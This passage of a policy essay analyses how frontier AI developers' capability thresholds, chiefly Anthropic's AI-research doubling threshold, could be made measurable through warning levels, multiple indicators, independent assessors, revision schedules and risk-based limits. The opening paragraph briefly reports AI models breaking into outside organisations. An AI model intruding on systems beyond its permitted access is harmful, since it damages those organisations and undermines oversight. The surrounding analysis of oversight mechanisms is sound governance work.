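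Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the AI Office's questions to the two companies after their models broke into outside organisations. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, and it asked about their security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. The Commission does not appear to have ruled yet on whether any developer's tiers are measurable or its safety margin is wide enough.

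### Earlier warning levels

Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for AI research, which would trigger less demanding safeguards, but the July version doesn't set any. The Code's "trigger points" are similar. A developer chooses points in advance at which it will run quick tests, and the results may lead to fuller ones. A point can be an amount of training compute or a date, and people can rarely dispute whether a date has passed.

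Two limits can also make an uncertain estimate easier to use. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of British nuclear power. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries that use two limits, companies whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of further cuts is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a plant's estimated risk is one in 100,000, an error of up to a factor of ten in either direction leaves it between the limits, so the plant may still run, though the error may change how much the operator should spend on safety.

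A warning level helps only if it leaves enough time to act and the developer can keep measuring after a model reaches it. Anthropic's automated research tasks stopped being useful as a warning once Claude Mythos Preview passed them.

### Several indicators

A policy can require several indicators, just as physicists were more confident of a temperature when different kinds of thermometer agreed on it. The policy must then specify how many indicators have to agree. Suppose each of three indicators has a 70% chance of detecting a real doubling and a 10% chance of reporting one when there is none, and that their errors are independent.

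| Indicators that must show a doubling | Chance of detecting a real doubling | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 97% | 27% |
| At least two | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

Requiring two out of three indicators is better in both respects than relying on one. But the advantage shrinks if the indicators share a fault. A benchmark index, a time horizon and a set of automated research tasks all rely heavily on problems with clear answers, so all three could overstate progress in the same way. A trial that times researchers with and without AI would be more independent, though METR has found that many developers no longer want to work without it.

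### An outside assessor

The Code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

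Anthropic's policy has stricter rules about who may conduct a full external review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But the reviewers only comment on Anthropic's reasoning. METR produced the estimate of 1.9, while Anthropic decided whether the threshold had been met. A policy could instead make the assessor's figure decisive.

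The assessor would need enough staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 in July 2026, as Stan reported. The policy would have to name the method as well as the assessor, because METR's estimate depended heavily on how it analysed the benchmarks.

### Dates for revision

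Under the Code, developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and must usually update the risk reports on their most capable models every six months. The experts who led the drafting also recommended reviewing the Code itself regularly, for example every two years, and making emergency changes only in very rare cases.

Anthropic has no such timetable for its definitions. It revised its policy four times in the five months after the February 2026 rewrite, and two of those revisions changed the threshold for AI research. Some changes settle real questions. In July, Anthropic decided that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

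A fixed date makes it harder for a company to change a definition just because one of its models is about to meet it. The policy could also require the assessor to publish results under both the old and new procedures for a year, so readers could tell whether a new verdict was due to a change in the models or in the method. But if time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and a test that suits models in January may be far too easy by December.

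### Starting from a tolerable risk

A threshold can have a clear procedure and a good assessor and still be at the wrong level. Koessler and colleagues propose a way to choose the level. A developer would first decide how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It would then map the routes from a model's abilities to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues thought developers mostly asked whether a model could cause a disaster, and paid too little attention to how likely one was.

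SaferAI published nine risk models of this kind for cyberattacks in December 2025. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how an AI model's benchmark scores affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Some estimates came from human experts and others from AI models imitating experts. SaferAI then combined the estimates and their uncertainty in a computer simulation.

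The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveyed biology and biosecurity experts in 2025 about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. A median doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, and in a risk model with several steps the disagreements multiply.

Suppose that 20 groups each attempt two major cyberattacks a year, that 1% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs $500 million. The expected yearly loss is

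20 × 2 × 0.01 × $500 million = $200 million

If society will accept an expected loss of $500 million, the capability threshold is the level at which a model raises the attackers' success rate to 2.5%. Now suppose that experts know the number of groups, the number of attempts and the cost of each success only to within a factor of three in either direction. If these errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they combine to a factor of

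3^√3 ≈ 6.7

The correct success rate for the threshold could then be anywhere from about 0.4% to 17%. At the low end, the attackers were already over the limit without help from AI.

With errors this large, it makes sense that Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They still see a benefit in stating the limit in advance, because a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to conclude that the model's risk is acceptable. They also warn that a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of risk.

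A limit on the proportional increase in risk would be easier to apply. If a model affects only the success rate, raising it from 1% to 2.5% multiplies the expected loss by 2.5, however many groups there are. But a limit on the increase doesn't help anyone decide whether the original risk was tolerable.

### The doubling threshold, rewritten

The table shows one way to fill the gaps in Anthropic's threshold. The choices are illustrative, and the baseline is the one METR used.

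| Part of the rule | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Index | Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a fixed list of benchmarks |
| Baseline period | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Method of fitting | One straight line through the record-setting models of the baseline period and another through those of the latest 12 months; the result is the later slope divided by the earlier one |
| Confidence level | 95% |
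| Assessor | METR, with full access to the data and the right to publish the result and its error range |
| Default if the range includes 2 | The company acts |
| Revision | Once a year, on a fixed date |

The next table shows the verdict for METR's estimate of 1.9 under each burden of proof, assuming the rewritten method would have given the same confidence interval. The other three estimates are invented, with intervals proportionally as wide as METR's.

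| Estimate | 95% interval | Act unless shown to be below 2 | Act once shown to be above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.9 | No action | No action |
| 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Act | No action |
| 2.3 | 1.8 to 3.4 | Act | No action |
| 3.0 | 2.4 to 4.4 | Act | Act |

At 1.9 the verdict depends entirely on the burden of proof. Under the default in the rewritten rule, Anthropic would have had to act.

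Collecting more data would be a slow way to avoid this dependence. The upper end of METR's interval is now 47% above its estimate of 1.9, and it would have to be within about 5% to show that the true value is below two. Random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take more than 50 times as much independent data. An earlier warning level would help more. If the policy called for lighter measures at 1.4, METR's whole interval would be above that level, and the policy would require action whichever way the burden of proof was assigned.

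The rewritten rule covers only observed progress. Anthropic based its November declaration that it had met its threshold on what it expected from future models, so a rule that required proof of a doubling would have been weaker than what the company did. The policy could add that Anthropic must also act if METR thinks a doubling within six months is more likely than not. That would supply the time limit that the current policy lacks, but the forecast would still be a matter of judgement.

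The assessor would also have to judge what caused any acceleration. The rewritten rule drops the comparison with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, because nobody can observe that pace. A company that doubled its progress by buying more chips would therefore cross the threshold too. METR could exclude such cases only by guessing, as it did in November, how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

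People could still object to the baseline, since AI tools were already speeding up research in 2025, or argue that the index leaves out too much of what matters about AI progress. The index would also need new benchmarks as models mastered the old ones. The rewritten rule wouldn't settle these disputes, but people would have them at the yearly revision, before anyone knew the next result.
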